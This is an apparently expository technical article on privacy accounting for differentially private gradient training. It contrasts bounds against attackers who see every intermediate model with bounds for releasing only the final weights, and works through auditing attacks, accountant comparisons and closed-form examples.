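# Privacy accounting for noisy gradient training when only the final model is released

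## Private training and what an attacker gets to see

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model to sensitive data so that the finished model reveals little about any one record, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemma language models with 50-token openings from about a million samples of the models' training data. Every Gemma model trained the ordinary way continued some of them with the original text or something very close to it. The researchers found no memorised text when they ran the same test on VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start.

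The usual method adds random noise to every training step. The trainer then uses the run's settings (the amount of noise, number of steps and batch size) to compute an upper bound on how much the run can reveal about the training data. This calculation is called privacy accounting. Standard accounting assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step, although most trainers publish only the final model. An attacker who sees only the final model should learn less, but it is hard to prove how much less, and for which kinds of model.

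### Neighbouring datasets, ε and δ

Differential privacy compares runs of the same randomised procedure on two datasets that differ in one record. Such datasets are called neighbours, and the literature defines them in several ways. Under the add/remove definition, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, while under the replace definition, both have the same size and one record differs. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses replace. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses add/remove because it allows the tightest analysis of the standard training algorithm. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so converting an add/remove privacy bound to replace roughly doubles it. The accounting for VaultGemma uses a third definition, "zeroing-out", in which the record stays in the count but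 contributes nothing to the gradient.

A privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record, so its guarantee protects sequences rather than people. A sequence that occurs twice counts as two records.

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

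$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

The inequality must hold in both directions. The δ term allows slack for rare outcomes, so a procedure that exposes a record completely with probability δ still satisfies the definition. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) explains that the standard advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of contributors.

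Setting δ aside, ε = 1 means that including a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e ≈ 2.7. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981. Mironov shows that the output can shift an attacker's odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. An attacker who starts out 50% confident that a record was used can reach at most 73% confidence at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

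Both values are common in practice. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects results for two image benchmarks, with ε ranging from 1 to 8. People accept the higher values because they allow better accuracy. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a well-known set of experiments on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, in which a network trained from scratch classified 56.8% of images correctly at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8.

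### The training step

Stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary way to train a neural network, draws a small batch of records, computes the direction in which the parameters should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves a little that way. It repeats this many times. DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced, changes each step in two ways. It limits how far any one record can pull, and it adds noise:

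$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{x\in B_t}\mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;x),\,C\big)+Z_t\Big),\qquad Z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

The vector θ_t holds the model parameters after t steps. Training starts at θ_0 and ends after T steps at the last iterate, θ_T. B_t is the batch for step t, and b is its expected size. The loss ℓ(θ_t; x) measures how badly the current model does on record x, ∇_θ ℓ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate. The noise Z_t is a fresh Gaussian vector at every step. I is the identity matrix, so each coordinate of Z_t has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.

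Clipping shortens a gradient g whenever its length exceeds the clipping norm C, and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g,C)=g\cdot\min\!\big(1,\;C/\lVert g\rVert_2\big).$$

Adding or removing one record therefore changes the sum by at most C, while the noise has standard deviation σC. Only the ratio of the noise to C matters, so privacy accounting uses σ. The standard analysis assumes that each record enters each batch independently with probability q = b/n, where n is the size of the dataset. Not knowing which records each batch contained makes an attack harder, and the resulting gain in privacy is called amplification by subsampling. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of about 0.61.

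Most proofs about the final model study a cleaner relative, Noisy-SGD. It does no clipping. The loss itself has gradients of length at most L (mathematicians call such a loss L-Lipschitz), and L does the job that C does in DP-SGD. Often the algorithm also projects the parameters back onto a bounded set K after each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_K\Big[\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{x\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;x)+Z_t\Big)\Big],$$

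where Π_K maps a point to the nearest point of K. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms*, analyse an algorithm of this kind, and so do Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Real neural networks satisfy neither condition by default: nothing bounds their gradients, and nobody usually confines their weights to a set chosen in advance. There is a difference in the bookkeeping too. Standard DP-SGD accounting ignores the learning rate, since an attacker who sees every step can simply divide it out. In results on Noisy-SGD, learning rate and batch size enter the bound.

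### The attacker as a tester

In membership inference, an attacker uses some output of training to guess whether a particular record was used. Statistically, this is a hypothesis test of whether the output came from dataset D, which lacks the record, or D′, which contains it. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple attack as its running example. The attacker computes the final model's loss on the record and guesses "used" if the loss is below a threshold. The false positive rate α is how often the attacker guesses "used" when the record was not used, and the false negative rate β is how often the attacker guesses "not used" when it was. Raising the threshold increases α and reduces β.

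Write P and Q for the output distributions under the two hypotheses. The trade-off function records the best that any test φ can do:

$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta_\phi:\ \alpha_\phi\le\alpha\}.$$

A higher curve means more privacy. If P and Q are identical, the curve is 1 − α and the attacker can do no better than random guessing. An (ε, δ) guarantee is a piecewise-linear lower bound on this curve.

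A smoother floor comes from a standard problem. Someone draws one number, either from the normal distribution N(0, 1) or from N(μ, 1), and the attacker has to say which. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if telling its neighbouring datasets apart is at least this hard at every false positive rate:

$$T\big(M(D),M(D')\big)(\alpha)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),$$

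with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A single DP-SGD step on the full dataset, without subsampling, fits this exactly. The record shifts a Gaussian by at most C when the standard deviation is σC, so the step is μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ under add/remove. As for what counts as a good μ, Dong and colleagues regard 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to 7% at once.

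Each μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Dong and colleagues give the exact conversion: a procedure is μ-GDP if and only if, for every ε ≥ 0, it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private with

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big).$$

At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27 and ε = 8 to μ = 1.67. This permits a second and more careful answer to what those two values allow. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, write out the highest true positive rate (1 − β) under each kind of guarantee, and putting in the numbers gives:

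| Guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ | False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, knowing only (ε, δ) | Highest true positive rate, knowing μ-GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, μ = 0.27 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| ε = 1, μ = 0.27 | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| ε = 8, μ = 1.67 | 1% | 99.97% | 26% |
| ε = 8, μ = 1.67 | 10% | 99.97% | 65% |

The gap at ε = 8 is very large because a single (ε, δ) pair also covers strange procedures that fail badly in ways Gaussian noise does not. DP-SGD usually behaves much like the Gaussian case. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the fit is good when σ is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ falls outside that range, so one would have to check the fit there. Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing values of ε at different δ. For example, a Gaussian procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ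 = 10⁻⁵.

Many proofs use another measure of distance between P and Q, the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1:

$$D_\lambda(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\,\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\!\lambda}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence D_λ averages a power of the likelihood ratio, and a larger λ puts more weight on the rare outputs that reveal the most about a record. A procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order λ with bound ρ if D_λ ≤ ρ for all neighbouring datasets. As λ goes to infinity, this becomes the original definition with δ = 0. For the two Gaussians above, D_λ = λμ²/2. The bounds are useful in proofs because they add up over steps under composition, the rule for combining steps whose outputs are all visible.

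Converting a Rényi bound back to ε makes the guarantee looser. In the simplest conversion, a Rényi bound ρ at order λ implies (ρ + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1), δ)-differential privacy. For the Gaussian with μ = 1.67, this gives ε ≈ 9.4 at the best λ, where the exact answer is 8. For μ = 0.27, it gives about 1.3 instead of 1. Tighter conversions exist, but some of the difference between two published bounds can come from this step rather than from what the attacker sees.

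### Three levels of access

All these definitions share a property called post-processing. If a procedure satisfies a guarantee, anything someone computes from its output without using the data again satisfies the same guarantee.

Possible attackers can be ordered by how much they see. An attacker who sees every intermediate model also sees the final weights, and one who has the final weights can compute the model's answers to any query. So a privacy bound that holds against the first attacker also holds against one who sees only the final weights, and a bound for the final weights also holds against one who can only send queries. Successful attacks carry over in the opposite direction. If an attacker can detect a record through queries alone, publishing the weights exposes that record at least as much.

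| What the attacker sees | Name | Typical deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Every model θ_0, …, θ_T | White-box accounting; "full state" in Modi and colleagues | Published checkpoints, federated training |
| The final weights θ_T only | Hidden-state model | Open-weight release, model stored on a phone |
| Answers of the final model to chosen inputs | Query access, often "black-box" | Hosted service |

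In the top row the attacker can subtract each model from the one before, undo the learning rate and read off every noisy gradient sum. That is why white-box accounting can treat training as a series of separate noisy releases. The vocabulary needs some care. Modi and colleagues point out that the auditing literature uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, and access to the final weights alone, which sounds like a white box, belongs in the middle row. (The "model" in "hidden-state model" is also a set of assumptions about the attacker, not a neural network.)

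According to *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), the analysis in the top row assumes published intermediate models because composition over visible steps was the only known way to analyse DP-SGD on deep networks.

Hiding the intermediate models takes away less than one might think. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, still grant the attacker:

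- the architecture of the network and the loss function
- the initial parameters θ_0
- every record in the dataset except the one in question
- the batches, in their own experiments and in some of the proofs

The attacker also knows the training algorithm and its settings, but not the noise, the models between θ_0 and θ_T, or whether the record was in the training data.

Some of these assumptions are realistic, even if they sound extreme. For example, fine-tuning a public model starts from a θ_0 that anyone can download. Abadi and colleagues go further and let the attacker control some or even all of the other records, because this cannot always be ruled out with crowdsourced data. Papers differ on whether the attacker knows the batches. If the attacker does, subsampling no longer amplifies privacy, and any remaining gain comes from hiding the intermediate models. This isolates the effect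 of hiding them, but the fair comparison is then with white-box accounting that also treats the batches as known.

A one-off release of trained weights is the deployment that best fits the hidden-state model. In a recent case, Google published VaultGemma's weights with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha and colleagues computed this guarantee with a standard accountant, which composes the privacy losses of the separate steps, so the stated ε would hold even against someone who had watched all 100,000 updates. Models that run on phones also fit, since Abadi and colleagues assume that attackers may be able to inspect the parameters of such models. A trainer can often create this setting deliberately. Modi and colleagues note that computing one's own gradients and publishing no checkpoints is enough.

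Some developers publish checkpoints along with the final model for research, which breaks the assumption that an attacker sees only the final model. Releasing successive versions from one continuing run also breaks it, because each earlier version is an intermediate model. Federated training fits the assumption least. Participants keep their data and send in gradient updates, and they normally need the current model to compute an update. A participant who turns hostile has therefore seen intermediate models throughout training and, as Nasr and colleagues observe, can also choose directly which gradient to submit.

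The checkpoints must also stay secret after the model is released. If they leak from a storage bucket a year later, a bound that relied on hiding them no longer applies, and the trainer has only the white-box bound for the same run.

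## Accounting when every intermediate model is visible

White-box accounting bounds what the T noisy gradient sums reveal, rather than analyzing the models directly. By post-processing, that bound also covers the final model. Dong and Ganesh (2026) explain in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* that it is then enough to study a worst case in which each sum is a single number.

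### From one step to a whole run

Take one step of DP-SGD in which each record enters the batch with probability q. The attacker sees the noisy sum and knows every other record in the batch, so the attacker can subtract the other records' clipped gradients. If the dataset lacks the record in question, pure noise remains. If the dataset contains it, the remainder is noise with probability 1 − q, and noise plus the record's clipped gradient v with probability q. In any direction perpendicular to v the remainder is noise either way, so only its component along v carries information. The worst case is a gradient of full length C. Dividing by C leaves a test on one number, which came from either P or Q:

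$$P=(1-q)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+q\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2),\qquad Q=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

These two distributions form a dominating pair for the step, meaning that no neighbouring datasets produce outputs that are easier to tell apart. The precise definition uses the hockey-stick divergence

$$H_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\int\max\{P(x)-\gamma\,Q(x),\,0\}\,dx .$$

At γ = e^ε, H_γ is the smallest δ for which the (ε, δ) inequality holds from P to Q. The pair (P, Q) dominates if, for every γ ≥ 0, its H_γ is at least as large as that of the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. Removing a record instead of adding one swaps P and Q, so an accountant computes ε for both orders and reports the larger value.

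The steps of a training run are not independent, because the gradient at each step depends on the current model and therefore on all the earlier noise. Composition still works because the bound on a single step holds for every possible current model. Even an attacker who knows the whole history up to step t faces a test at step t that is at least as hard as telling whether one fresh draw came from P or Q. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, states that if (P, Q) dominates each step whatever the current parameters, then the pair formed by T independent draws from P and T independent draws from Q dominates the whole run.

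This reduces the privacy analysis of training a billion-parameter network to a guessing game with T numbers. The resulting ε depends only on σ, q, T and δ, not on the architecture, loss, learning rate or data. This is why white-box accounting works for deep networks, where most other proof techniques fail. It also means that a run on harmless data gets the same ε as a run on worst-case data.

### Turning T steps into one ε

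There are two common ways to get from the T-fold pair to an (ε, δ) guarantee. The older one uses Rényi divergence. If one step has divergence ρ(λ) at order λ, then T steps have at most Tρ(λ), and the simplest conversion gives

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\lambda>1}\left[\,T\rho(\lambda)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda-1}\right].$$

The accountant tries many orders and keeps the smallest result. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced with DP-SGD in 2016, is an early form of this method. Nasr and colleagues recall that adding up the ε of each step gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks. The moments accountant made private deep learning credible because it could prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

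The numerical route follows the privacy loss, L = log(P(x)/Q(x)) for x drawn from P, which measures how strongly one observation points to the record's presence. Over independent draws the losses add. An accountant therefore computes the distribution of L for one step on a fine grid, convolves it with itself T times (the fast Fourier transform makes this cheap), and reads off

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{1-e^{\varepsilon-L},\,0\}\big].$$

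Rounding each loss upwards on the grid keeps the answer a valid upper bound. Researchers call such accountants lossless because the privacy loss distribution contains everything about the pair that affects the attacker's test, whereas a Rényi bound keeps only one moment at a time. Bok reports that both kinds have been deployed in Opacus, a library for PyTorch, and in Google's JAX-Privacy. Anyone reporting an ε from either library therefore needs to note which accountant produced it.

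Both routes rely on independent noise across steps. Some newer training methods correlate the noise, so that part of the noise added at one step cancels at later steps. Multiplying the pairs is then no longer valid in general. For one such method, Dong and Ganesh draw many simulated outputs y from P and average max{1 − e^ε Q(y)/P(y), 0}, which estimates δ directly. They then add a verification step that turns the estimate into a formal guarantee but requires slightly more noise.

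### Full batches and random batches

With full batches (q = 1), one can do the whole calculation by hand. Each step is μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. The privacy loss of such a step is itself normal, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². Summing T of them gives mean Tμ²/2 and variance Tμ², which is exactly the privacy loss of a single Gaussian test with a separation of √T μ. So T full-batch steps satisfy μ-GDP with

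$$\mu=\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

The simplest Rényi conversion, minimised over λ, gives ε = μ²/2 + μ√(2 log(1/δ)) for the same run. At σ = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the numbers are:

| Full-batch steps T | μ | Exact ε | ε from the simplest Rényi conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 91.8 | 98.0 |

In this formula, μ grows without limit as training continues. To keep μ fixed while training four times as long, the trainer must double the noise. For some losses, full-batch training leaks just as much when only the final model is released, but proving this requires a separate argument.

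Subsampling lowers the total a great deal, since a record that enters one batch in a hundred leaves no trace in the other 99. When q is small and T is large, a central limit theorem makes the composed test approximately Gaussian again. For independent sampling under add/remove, the approximation is

$$\mu\approx q\,\sqrt{T\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

At large σ this is close to q√T/σ, the full-batch value multiplied by the sampling rate. At small σ the exponential dominates, and at σ = 0.5 the result is 3.7 times q√T/σ. The formula is useful for intuition but unsafe for reporting, since it can substantially understate the privacy loss. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) warn of this in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* and use numerical accounting instead.

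Bok tabulates exact values for a closely related setting, with batches of fixed size and the replace definition of neighbours. At σ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the lossless accountants give these values of ε:

| Steps T | Sampling rate 0.0025 | Sampling rate 0.01 | Sampling rate 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.59 | 1.89 | 6.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.10 | 13.46 |
| 4,000 | 1.43 | 6.27 | 20 or more |
| 16,000 | 2.94 | 13.71 | 20 or more |
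| 64,000 | 6.27 | 20 or more | 20 or more |

With full batches, 1,000 steps at this noise level would give an ε of about 680. The table also shows the scaling expected from the central limit theorem, with quadrupling the sampling rate raising ε about as much as taking sixteen times as many steps. For example, 64,000 steps at a rate of 0.0025, 4,000 at 0.01 and 250 at 0.04 all give an ε between 6.2 and 6.7. Even with subsampling, ε keeps growing with T, though more slowly.

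At a lower sampling rate, the model trains on less data in the same number of steps. At a rate of 0.0025, 1,000 steps amount to 2.5 passes over the data, compared with 40 passes at 0.04. The averaged gradient also gets noisier, because the trainer divides the same noise by a smaller batch size.

The sampling used in training must also match the sampling assumed in the analysis, and often it does not. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), most implementations shuffle the data and split it into batches, then report an ε computed as if each record had entered each batch independently. Chua and colleagues had already shown that shuffling can give a weaker guarantee than independent sampling. When it does, the reported ε is too low, even for the attacker assumed in the accounting.

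### Attacks that reach the bound

For several years after 2016, the privacy of a finished training run kept "improving" as researchers found tighter ways to analyse the same algorithm. It was natural to ask how much further this could go. In 2021 Nasr and colleagues answered by building the attacker that the definition assumes. One program constructs two neighbouring datasets, a trainer runs DP-SGD on one of them, and a second program guesses which. Repeating this, usually 1,000 times, gives error rates, and the error rates give a lower bound on ε. (With 1,000 trials, even an attacker who is right every time can certify no more than ε = 5.60.)

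Researchers tested attackers of increasing power. The strongest could choose the whole dataset, set the inserted record's gradient directly and see every intermediate model. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, this attacker's lower bound on ε matched the proven upper bound of 2, so no better analysis could prove a smaller ε under the same assumptions.

That match depended on a very artificial dataset, in which the trainer fitted the model either to nothing at all or to a single record. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that natural data does little to blur the signal. Their canary is a gradient that is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals C. At each step they compute a noisy sum with the canary and another without it, and score each sum by its dot product with the canary. In a network with very many parameters, the gradients of ordinary records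 are nearly perpendicular to the canary and contribute almost nothing to the score. After rescaling, the scores follow N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it, as in the theoretical worst case.

Every step yields fresh scores, so two training runs suffice where earlier audits needed thousands. The 2023 audit also exploits the known shape of the noise. From upper confidence limits ᾱ and β̄ on the attacker's two error rates, it computes

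$$\mu\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(1-\bar\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar\beta),$$

then composes this over the steps and converts the result to ε. In a test on the worst-case dataset, 1,000 observations gave a tight estimate this way. An audit that worked from the (ε, δ) definition alone needed 100 million.

Calling the audit "tight" overstates what it confirms. It measures single steps and relies on the composition theorem for the rest, so it does not test composition separately. In most of the experiments the canary was in every batch, which tests the noise but not the privacy gained from subsampling. The attacker also chooses a gradient that a real record might never produce. The two papers therefore show that ordinary data elsewhere in the batch does not protect a worst-case record from someone who sees every step, but not that a typical record leaks this much.

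The standard calculation was also somewhat loose in at least one setting. In October 2026 Bok showed that, with fixed-size batches and the replace definition, an improved Rényi accountant can give a tighter bound on ε than the lossless accountants. At σ = 2, T = 1,000, a sampling rate of 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁸, it gives ε = 12.29, while the lossless accountants give 13.46.

A Rényi accountant can give a tighter bound than a lossless one, even though it discards information, because it places weaker demands on the dominating pair. A lossless accountant adds no error after the pair is chosen, but the pair itself can be too pessimistic. It must be at least as bad as every real case at every γ. Under replace adjacency, the worst case for γ above 1 differs from the worst case for γ below 1, so the accountant must combine them into a pair more pessimistic than either, and the excess builds up over many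 steps. A Rényi accountant needs a pair that is bad enough at only one order, and Bok finds such a pair among two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures.

The improvement is modest and doesn't always appear. At the same σ and δ, with a sampling rate of 0.0025 and only 250 steps, the new accountant gives ε = 1.45, against 0.59 from lossless accounting. The lossless accountants also give smaller values throughout Bok's comparisons at σ = 1 wherever ε stays below 20 for δ = 10⁻⁸. Since both results are valid upper bounds for the same run, a trainer can compute both and report the smaller.

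### The price of the worst case

A tight bound is useful only if models trained under it are accurate enough. On CIFAR-10, Modi and colleagues put the best non-private training at more than 99% accuracy, while Gomez and colleagues reproduced private results of 57% at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 8. The best CIFAR-10 result that Bao and Bindschaedler list for networks trained privately from scratch is only slightly higher, at 82.5% for ε = 8. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they list only 39.2% at ε = 8.

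Pretraining on other data can raise accuracy. In the same collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet reaches 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Pretraining helps when its data resembles the private task and needs no protection, since the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

In January 2026 Ertan and van Dijk proved that part of this cost is unavoidable against the worst-case attacker. They consider a single pass over shuffled data in M steps, so that each record appears in exactly one batch. They measure leakage by the separation κ, the greatest distance between the attacker's trade-off curve and the straight line for random guessing. It runs from 0 for perfect privacy to about 0.71 for none. Their theorem says that at least one of these must hold (up to a correction that is negligible for large M):

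$$\sigma\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\sqrt 2}-\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2\pi\ln M}}.$$

The proof uses an attacker who computes one score per step, scaled so that the noise has standard deviation 1, and looks only at the largest score. Without the record, the largest of the M scores is rarely much above √(2 ln M). Including the record raises one score by 1/σ. If σ is below the threshold, this increase is larger than √(2 ln M), and an attacker who sets the cut-off at 1/σ detects the record at least half the time. For M = 5,000, the false positive rate is below 10%.

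The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion image–text pairs. Independent sampling has the same threshold, but its κ bound is about 37% lower because a record may never enter a batch.

Meeting this threshold is necessary for good privacy but far from sufficient. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and noise at the threshold (σ = 0.29), ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25. Ertan and van Dijk trained networks at this noise level, and accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82.2% to 43.4%.

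But that drop overstates how much accuracy private training must lose. They had tuned most of the training settings for runs without noise, and they did not aim for peak accuracy. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, their own network reached 61.9%, and the 82.5% in Bao and Bindschaedler's collection came with a far stronger guarantee, ε = 8. The theorem is solid, but the low accuracy in the experiments reflects poorly suited settings more than a limit on private training.

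Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the attacker model, in which the attacker sees every noisy update. They suggest looking at different training algorithms, or at privacy definitions that do not have to hold for every possible dataset. Hiding the intermediate models is a smaller change, because it keeps the definition of differential privacy and withholds only information that most trainers never publish. It also prevents the attack in their proof, because that attack needs a separate score for every step and the final weights combine the effects of all M steps in a single vector.

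## Why the final model alone is hard to analyse

Training can reach the same final weights, θ_T, along many different paths. An attacker who sees only θ_T has to consider all of them, and so does anyone trying to bound what that attacker can learn. White-box accounting avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker sees the path training took.

### Averaging over hidden models

Suppose for now that the attacker knows the batches. Write G_t(θ) for the sum of clipped gradients that batch t produces at parameters θ. Given θ_t, the next model is a Gaussian draw with density

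$$k_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)=\text{density of }\ \mathcal N\!\Big(\theta_t-\tfrac{\eta}{b}\,G_t(\theta_t),\;s^2I\Big),\qquad s=\frac{\eta\sigma C}{b}.$$

The density of the final model multiplies these steps together and integrates over every model in between:

$$p(\theta_T)=\int\!\cdots\!\int\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}k_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)\;d\theta_1\cdots d\theta_{T-1}.$$

Each of these integrals runs over all the parameters. For VaultGemma, with a billion parameters and 100,000 steps, that makes about 10¹⁴ variables.

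With T = 2 there is only one hidden model, and for d parameters the integral is

$$p(\theta_2)=\frac{1}{(2\pi s^2)^{d}}\int \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1+\frac{\eta}{b}G_1(\theta_1)\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0+\frac{\eta}{b}G_0(\theta_0)\big\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)d\theta_1 .$$

The attacker knows θ₀, so G₀(θ₀) is a fixed vector and easy to handle. G₁(θ₁) is harder because the integral depends on its value at every θ₁ that might have occurred. If G₁ is constant or linear in θ₁, the exponent is quadratic and the result is another Gaussian. For a neural network, G₁ is a complicated function over the whole parameter space, and the integral has no general formula. A third step would start from this unknown distribution.

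When every model is visible, the integrals disappear. Write k′_t and p′ for the densities under the neighbouring dataset D′. The attacker's evidence splits into one term per step:

$$\log\frac{p'(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)}{p(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{k'_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)}{k_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)} .$$

At an observed θ_t, both gradient sums are plain vectors, so each term compares two Gaussians with known centres. Hiding the intermediate models replaces the product of ratios with its average over all the paths that end at θ_T:

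$$\frac{p'(\theta_T)}{p(\theta_T)}=\mathbb E_{D}\!\left[\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{k'_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)}{k_t(\theta_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)}\;\middle|\;\theta_T\right].$$

The likelihood ratio for the final model is an average of the ratios for the training paths that end at that model. Averaging cannot make the two datasets easier to distinguish, so hiding the intermediate models never makes privacy worse. But the logarithm of an average does not split into a sum over training steps. How much privacy improves depends on how much the ratios differ among paths with the same endpoint, and that depends on the loss function.

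### An example with constant gradients

The analysis is simple enough to do by hand when no gradient depends on the current model, as with a linear loss. As with a single visible step, subtracting what the attacker already knows and rescaling leaves a test on one number. With C = 1, this number is the sum of T noise draws, which has variance Tσ², plus 1 for every step that used the record.

If k of the T steps used it, the attacker has to tell N(0, Tσ²) from N(k, Tσ²). Compare the separation with that for an attacker who sees all the steps:

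$$\mu_{\text{final}}=\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt T},\qquad\qquad \mu_{\text{white-box}}=\frac{\sqrt k}{\sigma}.$$

Hiding the intermediate models thus lowers μ by a factor of √(k/T). For σ = 1, T = 25 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact conversion gives:

| Steps that use the record | μ, all models visible | μ, final model only | ε, all models visible | ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 5 | 5 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
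| 5 of 25 | 2.24 | 1 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Step 1 only | 1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.73 |

When losses are linear, hiding the intermediate models gives no extra privacy to a record used at every step. A white-box attacker, who sees every intermediate model, has T noisy measurements of the same quantity and can do no better than add them up, and the final model already contains their sum. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) concludes that any better bound for full-batch DP-SGD must exclude linear losses, even though they are among the best-behaved losses. White-box accounting proves that μ is at most √T/σ for any loss, and linear losses reach that value even when only the final model is released.

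A record used in only one step gains a lot of privacy, because the other 24 steps add noise but no information about it. Its Rényi privacy loss falls as 1/T, where T is the number of steps. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves the same rate for a record used at the first step, provided the later updates are non-expansive, meaning they never move two models further apart.

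### When later gradients depend on the model

Real gradients do depend on the current model, so an early push from one record changes the updates that follow. In the simplest version, each later step multiplies the current value by a factor a before adding fresh noise. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss does this, with a < 1 in a valley and a > 1 on a hilltop. (Clipping allows the hilltop case as long as the other records' gradients stay below C.) For a record used only at step 1,

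$$\mu=\frac{a^{\,T-1}}{\sigma\sqrt{1+a^2+a^4+\cdots+a^{2(T-1)}}}.$$

With σ = 1 and T = 25 again, the white-box values are still μ = 1 and ε = 4.4. The final model alone gives:

| Factor a | What later steps do to the early signal | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrink it | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Leave it alone | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | Amplify it | 0.42 | 1.6 |

For any a above 1, μ stays above √(1 − 1/a²)/σ however long training continues. Later steps still add noise, but the signal grows fast enough that the noise never hides it completely.

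At a = 0, each step erases the previous model. Steinke and colleagues get this behaviour from a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalises large weights. A record used at step 1 then has no effect on the final model. A record used at the last step is protected no better than in the white-box case (μ = 1/σ), because the update has also erased all the earlier noise, which would have helped to hide the record if the gradients were constant. A general proof can therefore count only on noise added from the record's own step onwards.

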